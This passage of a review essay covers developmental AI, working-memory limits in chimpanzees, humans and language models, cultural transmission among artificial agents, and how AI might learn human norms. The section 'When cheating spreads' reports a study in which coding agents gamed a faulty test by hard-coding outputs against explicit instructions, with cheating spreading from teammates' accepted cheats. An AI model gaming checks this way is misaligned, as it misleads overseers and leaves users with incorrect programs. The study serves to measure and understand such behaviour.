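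Small experiments are also a weak guide to large systems. The language model in the MAGELLAN experiments had 248 million adjustable connection strengths, tiny by current standards, and Gaven and colleagues advise against generalising their results to learning in the real world. IMAGINE and the video-game model each relied on knowledge built in by their designers, which Sutton warns against in his "bitter lesson". This criticism applies less to learning progress, because the same formula can be used for any activity with a measurable error.

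The most serious weakness of developmental AI is that it has produced nothing comparable to the mathematical proofs and long programming tasks that language models completed in 2026. Dupoux and colleagues think that fully autonomous learners with broad abilities are "probably decades away". Supporters of developmental AI could answer that proofs are the wrong test, since children don't produce them either. A fairer comparison would be how many attempts a system needs to learn a new game, or how many hours of speech it needs to acquire a language. Dupoux and colleagues suggest measuring both. The video-game model needed fewer attempts than people, but only with its list of possible rules.

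A machine that chooses what to learn is harder to control. Animals evolved drives, such as the drive to play, that usually help them but can also lead to addiction or self-harm. Dupoux and colleagues warn that artificial drives could go wrong in similar ways, and suggest that people should be able to inspect and restrict System M.

### What mainstream AI has adopted

Mainstream researchers have taken up many of these ideas separately. The examples below come from Dupoux and colleagues' survey of the field.

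| Developmental idea | Mainstream use | Difference from a child |
|---|---|---|
| Learning by both watching and acting | Developers train language models on text, then by reinforcement learning | Engineers fix the order in advance |
| Practising what is most useful | Some programs replay experiences that surprised them, or get tasks at the limit of their ability | Engineers usually choose the overall aim |
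| Curiosity | Rewards for novelty help agents explore video games | Few robots use it |
| Deciding when to think harder | Some language models switch between quick answers and long reasoning | The choice affects how the model answers, not how it learns |
| Learning during use | Experimental methods adjust a model while it works on a task | Children learn whole languages this way |

Nobody has yet combined these pieces in one system that manages its own learning over a long period. Engineers can therefore borrow from developmental AI without accepting all of premise 6, and so far they have done so where a single idea solved a problem they already had. Oudeyer's team has also adapted its curiosity algorithms, which use learning progress, for educational software that chooses the order of exercises for each pupil and is now widely used in schools.

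## Would a smaller working memory make machines more human-like?

Oudeyer ended his interview by suggesting that machines might benefit from a working memory as limited as ours. People can reason about only four to seven things at once, which he found strange in such a powerful brain. He wondered whether this limit pushed people to invent language and other cognitive tools. If it did, researchers who give AI ever more computing power may be removing a useful constraint. Eppe and Oudeyer present this as a hunch that is "still not very precise".

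### How much people can hold in mind

Working memory holds information briefly while a person uses it, such as when adding up the cost of shopping or remembering the beginning of a sentence at its end (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology, *Chimpanzees' working memory similar to ours*). In 1956 the psychologist George Miller put its limit at seven items, plus or minus two. In 2001 Nelson Cowan estimated it at about four "chunks".

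A chunk is anything a person treats as a single unit. The letters DRIBKCALB are hard to remember after a glance, but anyone who notices that they spell "blackbird" backwards has only one thing to remember. Words make good chunks, so language probably helps people get round the limit on working memory. The claim that people have language because of this limit goes further.

The size of working memory may be partly a result of language, not simply a cause of it. *Working Memory Constraints Scaffold Learning in Transformers under Data Scarcity* (Madhyastha and Adamcová, 2026) reports that newer theories treat memory for words as a skill that depends on a person's experience with language, not as a fixed number of slots.

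### Ayumu and the students

Oudeyer credits the primatologist Tetsuro Matsuzawa with a similar idea, the cognitive trade-off hypothesis, which holds that human ancestors lost some of their short-term memory as they gained language. In *Primate Memory*, Matsuzawa imagines an animal with a brown back, black legs and a white spot on its forehead crossing a forest path. A chimpanzee can memorise these features at a glance, while a human can call the animal an antelope and tell others about it. He told Live Science, in *Chimps Do Numbers Better Than Humans*, that a chimpanzee arriving at a fig tree has to notice quickly where the ripe fruit is and where the high-ranking males are sitting.

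His main evidence is a 2007 experiment by Inoue and Matsuzawa, *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees*. Three chimpanzee mothers and their young learned to touch the numerals 1 to 9 on a screen in order. In the hardest test, five numerals, such as 2, 3, 5, 8 and 9, appeared scattered on the screen for 650, 430 or 210 milliseconds before white squares covered them. The player then had to touch the squares in numerical order. A guess would succeed once in 120 attempts, and 210 milliseconds is too short to look around the screen.

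The researchers compared nine university students with the best young chimpanzee, Ayumu, and his mother, Ai. The students became less accurate as the time got shorter, but Ayumu did about equally well at all three durations. At 210 milliseconds he was right on about 79% of trials, far more than any student. Ai did worse than the average student.

But Ayumu had much more practice than the students. Each chimpanzee did ten sessions of 50 trials, after long training on easier versions, while each student did one session. Silberberg and Kearns (2009) reported in *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans* that two people became as accurate as Ayumu with practice. In 2010 Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson reported that two students substantially outperformed him after enough practice. Four people are a small sample, but they show that humans can do the task, which Oudeyer had described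 as "completely impossible" for humans and very easy for many monkeys.

### What is left of the trade-off

Ayumu's performance is still impressive, but it no longer suggests that human ancestors lost an ability that chimpanzees kept. *Symbolic representation of number in chimpanzees* (2009), the paper by Matsuzawa that Oudeyer cites, also reports that chimpanzees were worse than people at several other tasks, including imitation. This is consistent with a trade-off, but also with the simpler idea that people gained new abilities without losing any.

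Other tests show no clear advantage for chimpanzees. In the study that the Max Planck Institute describes, chimpanzees looked for food in a set of containers and had to remember which ones they had already searched. Some remembered at least their last four choices, which is close to Cowan's estimate for people. Unlike people, they didn't make the task easier by using a search strategy, such as working from left to right. Some researchers argue that chimpanzees can handle only two or three concepts at a time and that working memory grew during human evolution. This is the reverse of what Matsuzawa proposed.

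If chimpanzees and humans have similar working memory limits, those limits can't by themselves explain why only humans invented language. They could still have mattered in combination with something else, such as a greater need to cooperate.

Matsuzawa's hypothesis would also be of little use to AI even if it were true. Under the hypothesis, humans gave up some memory capacity in exchange for language, but an engineer whose computer has room for both has no reason to make that trade. Oudeyer needs the stronger claim that the memory limit was itself useful because it created a need for cognitive tools.

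### Limits on one mind and limits between minds

In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, Griffiths (2020) defends that stronger claim without relying on chimpanzees. He argues that three limits explain much of what distinguishes human intelligence from machine intelligence.

People have to learn everything from much less than a million hours of experience, so they need good initial assumptions. By contrast, the language model GPT-3 trained on over 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which would take one person more than 5,000 years to say aloud.

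People have limited computation, since each person has one brain and can't add another. Griffiths illustrates this with the Rubik's cube. Computers have found a solution of at most 20 moves for every position, but these solutions fill a gigantic table. The fastest human solvers use about 50 moves, but their method is far easier to remember and teach. A short booklet can explain it because it breaks the problem into stages, such as completing one side.

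Finally, human communication is limited because nobody can copy the contents of one brain into another. Griffiths attributes language, teaching and cumulative culture largely to this limit.

The difference between limited working memory and limited communication between minds matters for Oudeyer's conjecture. A woman with a perfect memory would still need language to tell others what she knew. People who could copy their memories directly to each other might manage without language, even if each could think about only a few things at once. The need for language therefore seems to come more from limited communication, although limits on each mind may affect the form a language takes.

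### How a narrow channel shapes a language

Kirby, Cornish and Smith (2008), in *Cumulative cultural evolution in the laboratory*, tested what happens to a language when each learner sees only part of it. They used 27 pictures of moving objects, which combined three shapes, three colours and three kinds of motion. At the start, each picture had a random made-up word. A student studied the words for 14 of the pictures, then had to name all 27. Her answers became the language for the next student, who also saw only about half of it. This continued for ten students. Nobody knew that the words came from another participant.

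In the first experiment, the languages became much easier to learn, mostly by losing words. Four chains of students started with 27 words each and ended with two to five. Some late students named every picture exactly as their predecessor had, including those they had never studied. But a language with so few words is of little use for telling a red square from a blue one. In one chain, "tuge" came to mean anything moving horizontally and "poi" anything spiralling.

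The second experiment was the same except that when a word stood for several pictures, the researchers kept only one of those pictures in the next student's lesson. The languages still became easier to learn, but they kept between 12 and 23 words. In one chain the words developed parts, with a beginning for the colour, a middle for the shape and an ending for the motion. Linguists call such a language compositional, because the meaning of each word depends on the meanings of its parts.

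A smaller invented language shows why this happens. Suppose there are nine pictures, and a learner studies only the five words in capitals.

| | Circle | Square | Triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | KALU | KAPEN | kaso |
| Blue | molu | MOPEN | MOSO |
| Black | TILU | tipen | tiso |

She can work out the other four and so pass on all nine words. "Kalu" and "kapen" share "ka", so "ka" means red, "lu" means circle and "pen" means square. She can then work out "mo" (blue) from "mopen", "so" (triangle) from "moso", and "ti" (black) from "tilu".

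If the nine words had nothing in common, she would have to invent the other four, and the originals would be lost. A word would have a five-in-nine chance of surviving each generation, and about a 0.3% chance of surviving ten.

A language can develop patterns without anyone designing them. Suppose two words for red things in a random language happen to begin with "ka". A learner who notices this may make up a third "ka" word for a red picture she hasn't studied. The next learner then has more examples of the pattern and is more likely to notice it. Patterns that help people guess words they haven't studied tend to last, and words that fit no pattern tend to disappear.

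Using "kalu" for all nine pictures would be even easier to pass on, and the languages in the first experiment moved in this direction. The filter in the second experiment prevented this, much as the need to be understood would in real life. A narrow channel favours languages that learners can reconstruct from a part, but such a language becomes expressive as well only if there is also pressure against ambiguity.

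The students already spoke a compositional language, which may have helped them notice word parts. Kirby and colleagues reply that if the students had simply copied their own language, the two experiments would not have produced such different results. The students started with words, so the experiments are about how a language acquires structure, not why anyone first invented one.

Memory limits can have a similar effect. In Cornish, Dale and colleagues' *Sequence Memory Constraints Give Rise to Language-Like Structure through Iterated Learning* (2017), each person studied a set of meaningless sequences and tried to recall them one by one, and the next person studied those attempts. The sequences gradually developed statistical patterns like those of real languages. A poor memory mostly causes mistakes in one person, but the mistakes that make the material easier to remember accumulate along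 a chain of people. This is the best support for Oudeyer's conjecture, though the limited memory benefits the language and its later learners rather than the person who has it.

### Language models that forget

If languages have adapted to learners with small memories, perhaps a machine with a small memory would learn them more easily. The developmental psychologist Elissa Newport proposed in 1990 that children learn grammar well partly because they can take in only a little at a time, an idea called "less is more". In 1993 Jeff Elman found that a small neural network learned a toy grammar better if its memory was limited at first.

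Most language models have no such limit. They use a mechanism called attention to draw on any earlier word in their context. Researchers can weaken attention to distant words or block it completely.

In *Developmentally-plausible Working Memory Shapes a Critical Period for Language Acquisition*, Mita, Yoshida and Oseki (2025) trained small models on 5 million words of speech to children. They reduced the models' attention to a word in proportion to its distance, and multiplied this penalty by 0.6 after each pass through the data, so that less than a tenth of it remained after five passes. They then tested which of two similar sentences a model gave a higher probability, such as "The lie on the foot is flat" and "The lies on the foot is flat".

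The model whose memory grew chose the grammatical sentence 62.2% of the time, compared with 56.5% for a model with no limit and 56.8% for one with a fixed limit. Guessing would give 50%. The growing memory raised the score from 70.8% to 95.2% on the choice between forms like "he" and "him", but lowered it from 73.3% to 43.1% on sentences that leave out a repeated word. No model did better than guessing on pairs like the one about the foot.

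In *Human-like Fleeting Memory Improves Language Learning but Impairs Reading Time Prediction*, Thamma and Heilbron (2025) made models' memory fade with distance throughout training. On its own, this made the models worse, and they even misspelled words because they lost track of the pieces within a word. The fading became helpful when the models could remember the last three to seven words perfectly. Grammar scores then rose by about 1 percentage point with 10 million words of training and 2.3 points with 100 million.

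Researchers also compare models with people reading, because a model can learn better without being more human-like. People tend to slow down at unexpected words. A word's "surprisal" is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave it, so a word with a probability of one in eight has a surprisal of 3. If a model processes text as people do, its surprisal should help predict how long they spend on each word. Thamma and Heilbron's forgetful models had a more human-like memory than their models with perfect memory, but they predicted reading times less accurately.

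The 2026 experiments had conflicting results. Madhyastha and Adamcová let each token draw on only the last 4 to 9 tokens, to match Miller's and Cowan's estimates. Bu, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of limit in *Beyond Static and Linear*.

| Experiment | Limit on memory | Grammar | Fit to human reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mita and colleagues | Strong at first, then relaxed | Better overall | Not tested |
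| Thamma and Heilbron | Fading after a few words | Slightly better | Worse |
| Madhyastha and Adamcová | Only the last 4 to 9 tokens | Better, mainly with little training data | Better |
| Bu and colleagues | Several, fixed or changing | Better with one gradually relaxed limit | No significant improvement |

In Bu and colleagues' tests, models that could use only the last 2, 3 or 5 tokens predicted reading times significantly worse than unlimited models. This seems to contradict Madhyastha and Adamcová, but the difference may come from the number of layers in the models. The limit applies to each layer separately, so every added layer lets a model use information from further back. With a limit of 5 tokens, a two-layer model like some of Bu and colleagues' can reach back 8 tokens, while the 12-layer design Madhyastha and Adamcová used can reach back 48, much more than a person's working memory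 holds.

Bu and colleagues also tried the same kind of limit as Mita and colleagues, but did not reproduce their improvement in grammar. Grammar improved only when the amount of forgetting depended on which words came in between, not just on distance. Memory limits therefore sometimes help small models learn grammar, but it isn't yet clear which limits help or why.

The benefit probably doesn't extend to large models. Thamma and Heilbron think memory limits help because nearby words usually matter most, and a model that trains on billions of words can learn this from the data. In the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games, GPT-6 Astra did far better when its setup preserved more of its earlier reasoning.

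### Which limits a machine needs

Even poorly performing models with small memories serve Oudeyer's aim of understanding people, because researchers can use them to test ideas about human memory. When the aim is to build a capable machine, Griffiths's rule is to expect human-like solutions where the machine faces human-like constraints. A distant space probe with little power and a slow radio link would have to learn from few examples, limit its computation and choose carefully what to send home, whereas an office assistant running in a data centre has none of these problems.

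An AI assistant's users have limited working memory, even if the assistant doesn't. If it reads out twelve possible meeting times, most people will have forgotten the first by the time they hear the last. An assistant in the human niche needs to allow for the limits of human memory, but it can do so without having the same limits.

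## What happens when artificial agents learn from one another?

When chains of students passed on an invented language, it became easier to learn, although nobody was trying to improve it. In the human niche Oudeyer describes, people also alter what they copy, which changes what the next generation has to learn. To have a machine learn in such a world, a builder could place it among people, which is slow, or create a society of machines. Researchers have tried the second approach with agents as simple as a single artificial neuron and with networks of 256 language models. Such a society is worth building only if its members achieve more than one of them would alone, and they must keep advancing for it to resemble human culture.

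### Running out of new data

*A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues, 2024) argues that the bottleneck in AI is shifting from absorbing data to generating it. Models have improved by training on ever larger collections of human work, but a fixed collection contains only what people have already found. For example, the paper says that an algorithm trained on everything people knew before the double-slit experiment, which later helped give rise to quantum physics, could not have predicted the result.

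Reinforcement learning agents generate their own data by acting, so in principle they never run out. But in a small, unchanging world they soon find something that works, repeat it and see nothing new. Curiosity helps, but a curious agent has to divide its time between exploring and getting better at what it already does, and its designer still has to decide in which direction it should explore. Language models that train naively on their own output lose rare cases from their data, and they lose more with each round of retraining.

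Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues instead propose "compounding innovation", in which using one invention creates the conditions for the next. Suppose a village gets better fishing nets and catches more than it can eat. It now has a reason to work out how to dry fish, and then a reason to trade for salt. Each success leads to a new problem, so the villagers keep innovating without setting out to explore. This is the feedback loop of Oudeyer's premise 3, which Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues offer as a way to build machines. They think it comes from three kinds of social structure.

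In collective living, individuals share a place but need not recognise one another. Crowding gives them a reason to try something new, because once everyone else has picked the berries beside a path, a forager does better away from it. Arms races also give them a reason to change. Faster cheetahs favour faster gazelles, which favour even faster cheetahs, and each side always faces opponents of about its own ability.

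A program that learns by playing against itself faces an opponent of its own skill. A beginner that trained against a grandmaster would lose every game and learn nothing, but it can sometimes beat another beginner. Self-play stalls in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss. As the players improve, fewer strategies remain worth playing, until those left beat one another in a circle, like rock, paper and scissors, and the players have little new to learn from.

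In social relationships, individuals recognise one another. They can return favours and form alliances, which makes it useful to cheat, to detect cheats and to avoid detection. They can also imitate one another, but imitation alone stalls because a learner can copy only what somebody already does. If inventing takes a lot of effort, imitators may also displace inventors, as in Rogers's fishing village.

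In major evolutionary transitions, separate units become parts of a larger one, as single cells did when animals evolved. The larger unit can then control what its parts encounter, so that they cooperate and specialise. The drawback is that the parts tend to become simpler. Some social insects, for example, have specialised castes with smaller brains. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues think language arguably began such a transition in humans but did not complete it. People belong to several overlapping groups and can leave them, while institutions influence people's behaviour through reputation, punishment and pay.

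The argument is mostly an analogy with biology. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues concede that each mechanism has had only partial success in AI, and their suggestion that combining them would work better is untested. The agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 2026 produced new knowledge without such a society, but mathematicians can check a proof by computer, and few other parts of human culture have such a reliable way to filter out bad ideas.

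### Learning a route from an expert

A society of learners first needs members that can learn from one another. In *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2023), an agent moved around a simulated landscape of hills and obstacles containing several coloured spheres. It gained a point for entering the next sphere in the right order and lost one for entering a wrong sphere. The order changed between episodes, so the agent had to discover it each time. With n spheres, the chance of picking a rewarded order at random is 2/(n − 1)!, or one in three for four spheres and one in twelve for five.

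During training, a scripted expert that knew the order came and went, which gave the agent a reason to remember what it had seen. The agent also had to predict the expert's position, which taught it to pay attention to the expert. In the full version, the landscapes became harder as the agent improved.

The researchers measured cultural transmission as

CT = ½ × (A_full − A_solo)/E + ½ × (A_half − A_solo)/E,

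where E is the expert's score and the three A's are the agent's scores with the expert present throughout, absent throughout, or present for only the first half. Suppose the expert scores 20. An agent that follows the expert but remembers nothing scores 20, 0 and 10, so its CT is 0.75. If it also remembers the route after the expert leaves, it scores 20, 0 and 20, and its CT is 1. An agent that ignores the expert has a CT of 0.

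Agents that trained without an expert earned nothing. They learned to avoid the spheres, because a guess was more likely to lose a point than to gain one. Agents that trained with an expert first followed it and then learned to remember its route. In the simplest landscape, they eventually learned to work out the order of the spheres by trial and error with no expert present, which no agent learned to do alone. They even did slightly better than the expert, but this took further reinforcement learning beyond copying. It was possible partly because the expert wasted time going through the middle of each sphere when touching the edge was enough.

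The agent copied the expert very faithfully. Going round the spheres in either direction earned the same reward, yet in 1,000 trials the agent always went the way it had seen the expert go. It also copied an expert that took a wrong route, and kept to that route after the expert had left. Every expert in its training was nearly perfect, so it had no chance to learn when not to copy one.

An earlier version of the work, *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), reports a cultural transmission (CT) score of 0.85 on unfamiliar four-sphere tasks in which the expert was a recording of a person. All the recordings came from one member of the research team, so the agents may not learn as well from other people. The experiments also stopped after one step, from expert to learner, so knowledge could not build up across successive learners.

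### Passing skills down the generations

Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, trained successive generations of agents to guess a hidden sequence of digits, visit goals in an unknown order, or find a short route through cities whose positions they couldn't fully see. Each generation could watch the one before it, but less and less often, until it had to act alone. The agents earned rewards only for their own performance, not for copying. The researchers compared them with a single agent that had as much experience as all the generations together.

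They tried this in two ways. In one, the agents' weights stayed fixed and each agent built up knowledge in its short-term memory during the task. In the other, every generation trained a new network from random weights.

In both cases, later generations did better than the single agent. On the digit task with new networks, one round of learning from predecessors was enough to beat a single agent that had trained for as long as five generations. On the task of finding a route through 24 cities, it took two generations to beat the single agent, and later generations improved much less.

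Part of this advantage comes from starting afresh and has little to do with culture. A network that trains for a long time tends to get stuck on what it learned first, and a new generation avoids this. Resetting part of the network also helped agents that had no predecessors to watch. But agents with both resets and predecessors did best, so learning from others also helped.

In the version with fixed weights, the agents first practised with an expert that made deliberate mistakes. Agents whose expert was too accurate came to depend on it and later added little of their own, while those whose expert was too erratic never learned to use what others did. On the digit task, agents whose expert fell between these extremes later surpassed it. Builders might therefore get better results by giving a learner fallible teachers instead of perfect ones.

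These experiments are good evidence of a simple form of cumulative culture, but the accumulation could not have gone on for long, because the sequences had at most 24 digits and any set of cities has a shortest route. Nothing one generation learned changed the problem for the next, so the experiments lack the feedback that makes innovation compound.

### Who learns from whom

A group also has to avoid agreeing too soon. *Social Network Structure Shapes Innovation* (Nisioti, Mahaut and colleagues, including Oudeyer, 2022) tested this with a game in which players combine elements to make new ones. Ten agents each played their own copy of the game and shared memories of past moves with their neighbours.

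In the "merging paths" task, two separate lines of invention each lead to a modest reward. The best result comes from following both partway, then combining them, roughly as Gutenberg adapted the screw press for printing. In the "best of ten" task, only one of ten lines leads to the best result. The table shows the share of 20 runs in which at least one agent found the best result.

| Who shared with whom | Merging paths | Best of ten |
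|---|---|---|
| Pairs, with occasional visits between pairs | 65% or 75% (the paper gives both) | 60% |
| Ten agents, no sharing | 40% | 0% |
| Neighbours plus a few distant contacts | 30% | 10% |
| Neighbours in a ring | 20% | 10% |
| Everyone with everyone | 0% | 0% |
| One agent alone | 30% | 0% |

On the best-of-ten task, the pairs that exchanged visits did significantly better than every other arrangement. On the merging-paths task, their lead over the ten agents that shared nothing could be due to chance. Sharing brought no clear benefit on a third task, which had only one line of invention.

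When every agent shared with every other, each agent's memories became more varied but the group's became less so, at least in the two simpler tasks. All the agents could then pursue the same early success and miss the better one. The pairs stayed apart long enough to discover different things and met often enough to share them. In the best-of-ten task, the group made an invention that a lone agent never did, but it could go no further because the researchers had defined the last invention in advance.

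*A Neural Network model of Cultural Evolution* by Cox and Adams (2026) is about choosing whom to copy. Each agent is one artificial neuron with two inputs. It receives a mixture of two hidden signals and adjusts its input weights until it picks out one of them. Of 100 agents that learned alone, 70 picked out the easier signal and 30 the harder one, which Cox and Adams stipulated was more useful.

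They then let each agent switch at random between learning alone and copying another agent. Every agent ended up with the easier signal, including those that had already found the harder one. The result changed when better teachers had more influence. Cox and Adams multiplied the effect of each lesson by

a × (cos φ)^b,

where φ is the angle between the teacher's weights and the useful solution. They call this factor "Light" and suggest that it could stand for prestige, trust or science. With a = 2 and b = 5.5, a teacher that has the useful solution gets a factor of 2. A teacher 60 degrees away gets about 0.04, and one that has the easier solution, 90 degrees away, gets zero.

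With these settings, one agent that knew the harder signal eventually converted 99 others. The formula largely explains this result, since the 99 had almost no influence on one another, though Cox and Adams found it surprising. The formula also assumes that learners can somehow identify a good teacher before they know the answer themselves. The group learned nothing that one agent could not learn alone, because 30 of the 100 had found the harder signal without help, and improvement stopped once everyone had it. Cox and Adams are now studying richer versions in which a group might find solutions that no isolated agent could.

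### Conventions among language models

Language models already contain a great deal of human culture, so the more interesting question is whether a group of them creates any of its own. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had 24 copies of a model play a naming game similar to the one Luc Steels devised for robots. In each turn, two randomly chosen copies each picked one of ten letters. They gained 100 points if they matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each copy had a memory of its last five turns and was given no information that it belonged to a group.

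Every group settled on one letter. With three of the four models this took about 15 rounds, and groups of up to 200 also agreed. Although no letter was better than another, groups settled on some much more often than others, even when individual copies had no preference at the start.

The cause was an asymmetry in how the copies reacted to failure. In one test with the letters M and Q, copies of Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time on their first turn, which is consistent with chance. They nearly always kept their letter after a match and switched after a mismatch. But copies that had failed with M and then with Q went back to M 84.8% of the time, while those that had failed with Q and then with M went back to Q only 45.1% of the time. This gave M a lead by the third turn, which made copies using M more likely to meet others using it.

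Once a group had agreed on a convention, it normally kept it indefinitely. To test what would change it, Ashery and colleagues added agents that always used the other letter. The share needed to convert the rest ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. In one case, a group abandoned its weaker convention without outside pressure. These groups can form conventions and sometimes replace them, but they don't keep inventing new ones as children in a playground do. The conventions also can't improve, because agreeing on M is worth as much as agreeing on Q.

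Larger populations may differ less from one another. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) describes a follow-up by some of the same researchers, with four models and eleven pairs of competing words. As populations grew, the collective preference became stronger. Above a certain size, every population that reached agreement chose the same word. The paper doesn't count such a regularity as a norm, because a norm could have turned out differently. If this result is typical, filling a world with thousands of copies of one model might produce a single set of customs. An agent that had learned them in one group would then have little to learn in the next.

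### Cooperation over ten generations

Cooperation can get better or worse, unlike the choice of a letter. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) uses a game in which 12 agents each start with 10 units. In each round, half of the agents decide how much to give to a partner, who receives twice that amount. If all are selfish, they stay at 10, but generosity makes the group richer. No two agents meet twice, so a generous agent can benefit only if others hear of its generosity and reward it.

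In a simple model of such games, giving only to those with a good record keeps freeloaders out if qb > c, where c is what the giver loses, b is what the recipient gains, and q is the chance that the giver knows the recipient's record. If the recipient gains twice what the giver loses, the giver has to know the record more than half the time. However, agents that give to everybody do just as well as those that check, so they can become common, and freeloaders can then return. More stable rules also take into account whom an agent refused to help, since refusing a freeloader is different from refusing someone generous.

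After 12 rounds, the six richest agents survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. This cycle continued for ten generations. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents earned significantly more than groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash agents, which earned more than GPT-4o groups. The Claude groups developed increasingly elaborate ways of rewarding generosity and punishing freeloaders. The Gemini groups' strategies became little more elaborate, and the GPT-4o groups became less trusting over the generations. When agents could also pay to punish others, only the Claude groups used this to earn more.

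Results therefore improved with one model and declined with another when agents inherited strategies. They also varied between runs of the same model, apparently because of small differences in the first generation's strategies. The successful groups earned more than any agent could by keeping to itself, but ten generations are too few to show where their improvement would have stopped. All three models are more than two years old, and much newer Claude agents largely gave up restraint in the orchard game, so success in one game is a weak guide to behaviour in another.

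### When cheating spreads

Agents can also learn bad habits from one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents in total. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. Each agent had to write a program, but one of the tests for it was wrong. For example, a test might expect a program that adds numbers to return 6 for 2 and 3, so correct code would fail. The agent could report the faulty test, or it could cheat by making the program return 6 in that one case. The instructions explicitly forbade this kind of cheating.

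| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work in the team's shared record | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat in the record, marked "accepted" | 94% |
| A cheat in the record after an AI reviewer had judged it, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |
| Network of 256 agents, no cheating neighbour | 2% |
| Network of 256 agents, at least one cheating neighbour | 44% |

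These figures are for one model, gpt-5.6-luna, and come from several experiments, so small differences between rows mean little. The jump from 7% to 94% is far too large to be explained by differences between the experiments.

The agents seem to have treated acceptance as permission. When agents working alone read one added sentence saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that saw an empty record without this sentence. In another experiment, a note saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced cheating from 96% to 68%. The agents also learned how to cheat from examples. Seeing a working cheat with no name or label attached raised the number of lone agents that cheated from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60.

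Cook and colleagues' agents and Vaid's agents both learned from work that had scored well. In Cook and colleagues' tasks, a high score meant that the agent had solved the problem. Vaid's test was faulty and failed every correct program, so agents could pass it only with an incorrect one. They rarely passed it alone but did so in teams, which left whoever needed the program worse off. Learning from others can therefore improve a group's work or corrupt it, depending on how well the scores measure what people want.

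Cheating persisted mainly while an agent could still see its own history, and there is little sign that it became a tradition. In the networks, where nothing was labeled "accepted", the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% over three more rounds and was still rising when the problem ended. On the next problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, the corresponding rates were 39% and 32%.

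Warnings from honest agents helped most when they came early. In the networks, these warnings limited cheating to 12% instead of 30%. In teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if the record already marked the cheat as accepted.

Other OpenAI models and two open models also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and never cheated, reporting the faulty test every time. Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking of models may depend on the setting. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. How often cheating starts and spreads in ordinary work is still unknown.

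## Can a human environment teach an AI human norms?

Agents that copied a teammate's cheating had, in effect, learned a norm from that teammate. Alignment is the problem of making AI act as people intend. If Oudeyer is right about the human niche, part of this problem is harder than it looks, because any fixed list of rules would miss unwritten customs and go out of date. To stay useful for years, an AI office assistant would have to learn norms from the people around it, much as a new employee does.

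### Norms as patterns of approval

The assistant would be learning norms, which *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) defines as behaviours that people encourage, even among strangers, through a shared pattern of approval and disapproval. For example, a cinema audience glares at anyone who talks during the film. The pattern is also a convention, because people keep it up mainly because others do.

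Norms can be arbitrary and still matter enormously to people. Some Russian Christians accepted persecution rather than switch from two fingers to three when making the sign of the cross. Norms also depend on the situation and people's roles, and some change quickly. Damon Centola and colleagues found in 2018 that once a minority reached about a quarter of a group, everyone else adopted its convention.

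In this theory, people act as if they first asked what kind of situation they were in and what their role was, and then did what someone in that role would do. They usually do this automatically. They can also learn a norm without experiencing disapproval themselves. An employee can learn one from hearing that a colleague got into trouble for forwarding an email, whereas an agent that learned only from its own rewards would have to make the mistake first.

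The learner has to recognise disapproval, which people express differently in different cultures. The anthropologist Jean Briggs, who lived with Inuit people in northern Canada, misunderstood her hosts' warnings about showing emotion in public, so they had to make the warnings stronger and stronger. Other norms are hard to put into words. People agree on when someone is standing too close, for example, but can't state the exact rule.

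Language models have already learned many norms from text. In 2016, AI safety researchers worried about how to make a cleaning robot throw away a sweet wrapper but not a phone. Today's models can make this distinction. Leibo and colleagues argue that they often lack context instead. A chatbot can't tell whether it is talking to one person in a library or a crowd in a casino, so its developers make it speak blandly everywhere.

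An AI can't use existing text to learn a norm that a group has just invented. In *Reading the Room* (2026), a language model joins a community of agents that debate questions. The other agents share their answers and reasoning only with those that follow a hidden, arbitrary norm. Newcomers that followed the norm better also answered more accurately, because they benefited from the debate. They therefore had a strong incentive to learn the norm, an incentive that an assistant in an ordinary office might not have.

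### Living with disagreement

People in the same office may disagree about what is appropriate. One response is to look for the values they would share if they thought hard enough. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI should pursue humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished they were.

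Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing … quilt*, reject what they call the "Axiom of Rational Convergence", the assumption that rational people would eventually agree on a single ethics under ideal conditions. They treat disagreement as permanent. For instance, some people think it fair to share equally, while others would share according to need, effort or rank. Societies hold together anyway, through courts, legislatures and habits of compromise. Someone who loses a lawsuit may still think he was right but accept the ruling because he accepts the court's authority.

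They draw four principles from this:

1. An AI system should have information about where it is working and with whom.
2. Each community should be able to adjust the norms of the systems it uses, within limits set by the wider society.
3. Systems should keep learning from approval and disapproval.
4. Users, developers, companies and governments should share authority over the norms.

The same model could then run a comedy-writing app and a technical support app. A mildly offensive joke might be fine in the first but not in the second, and the user's choice of app shows which norms apply.

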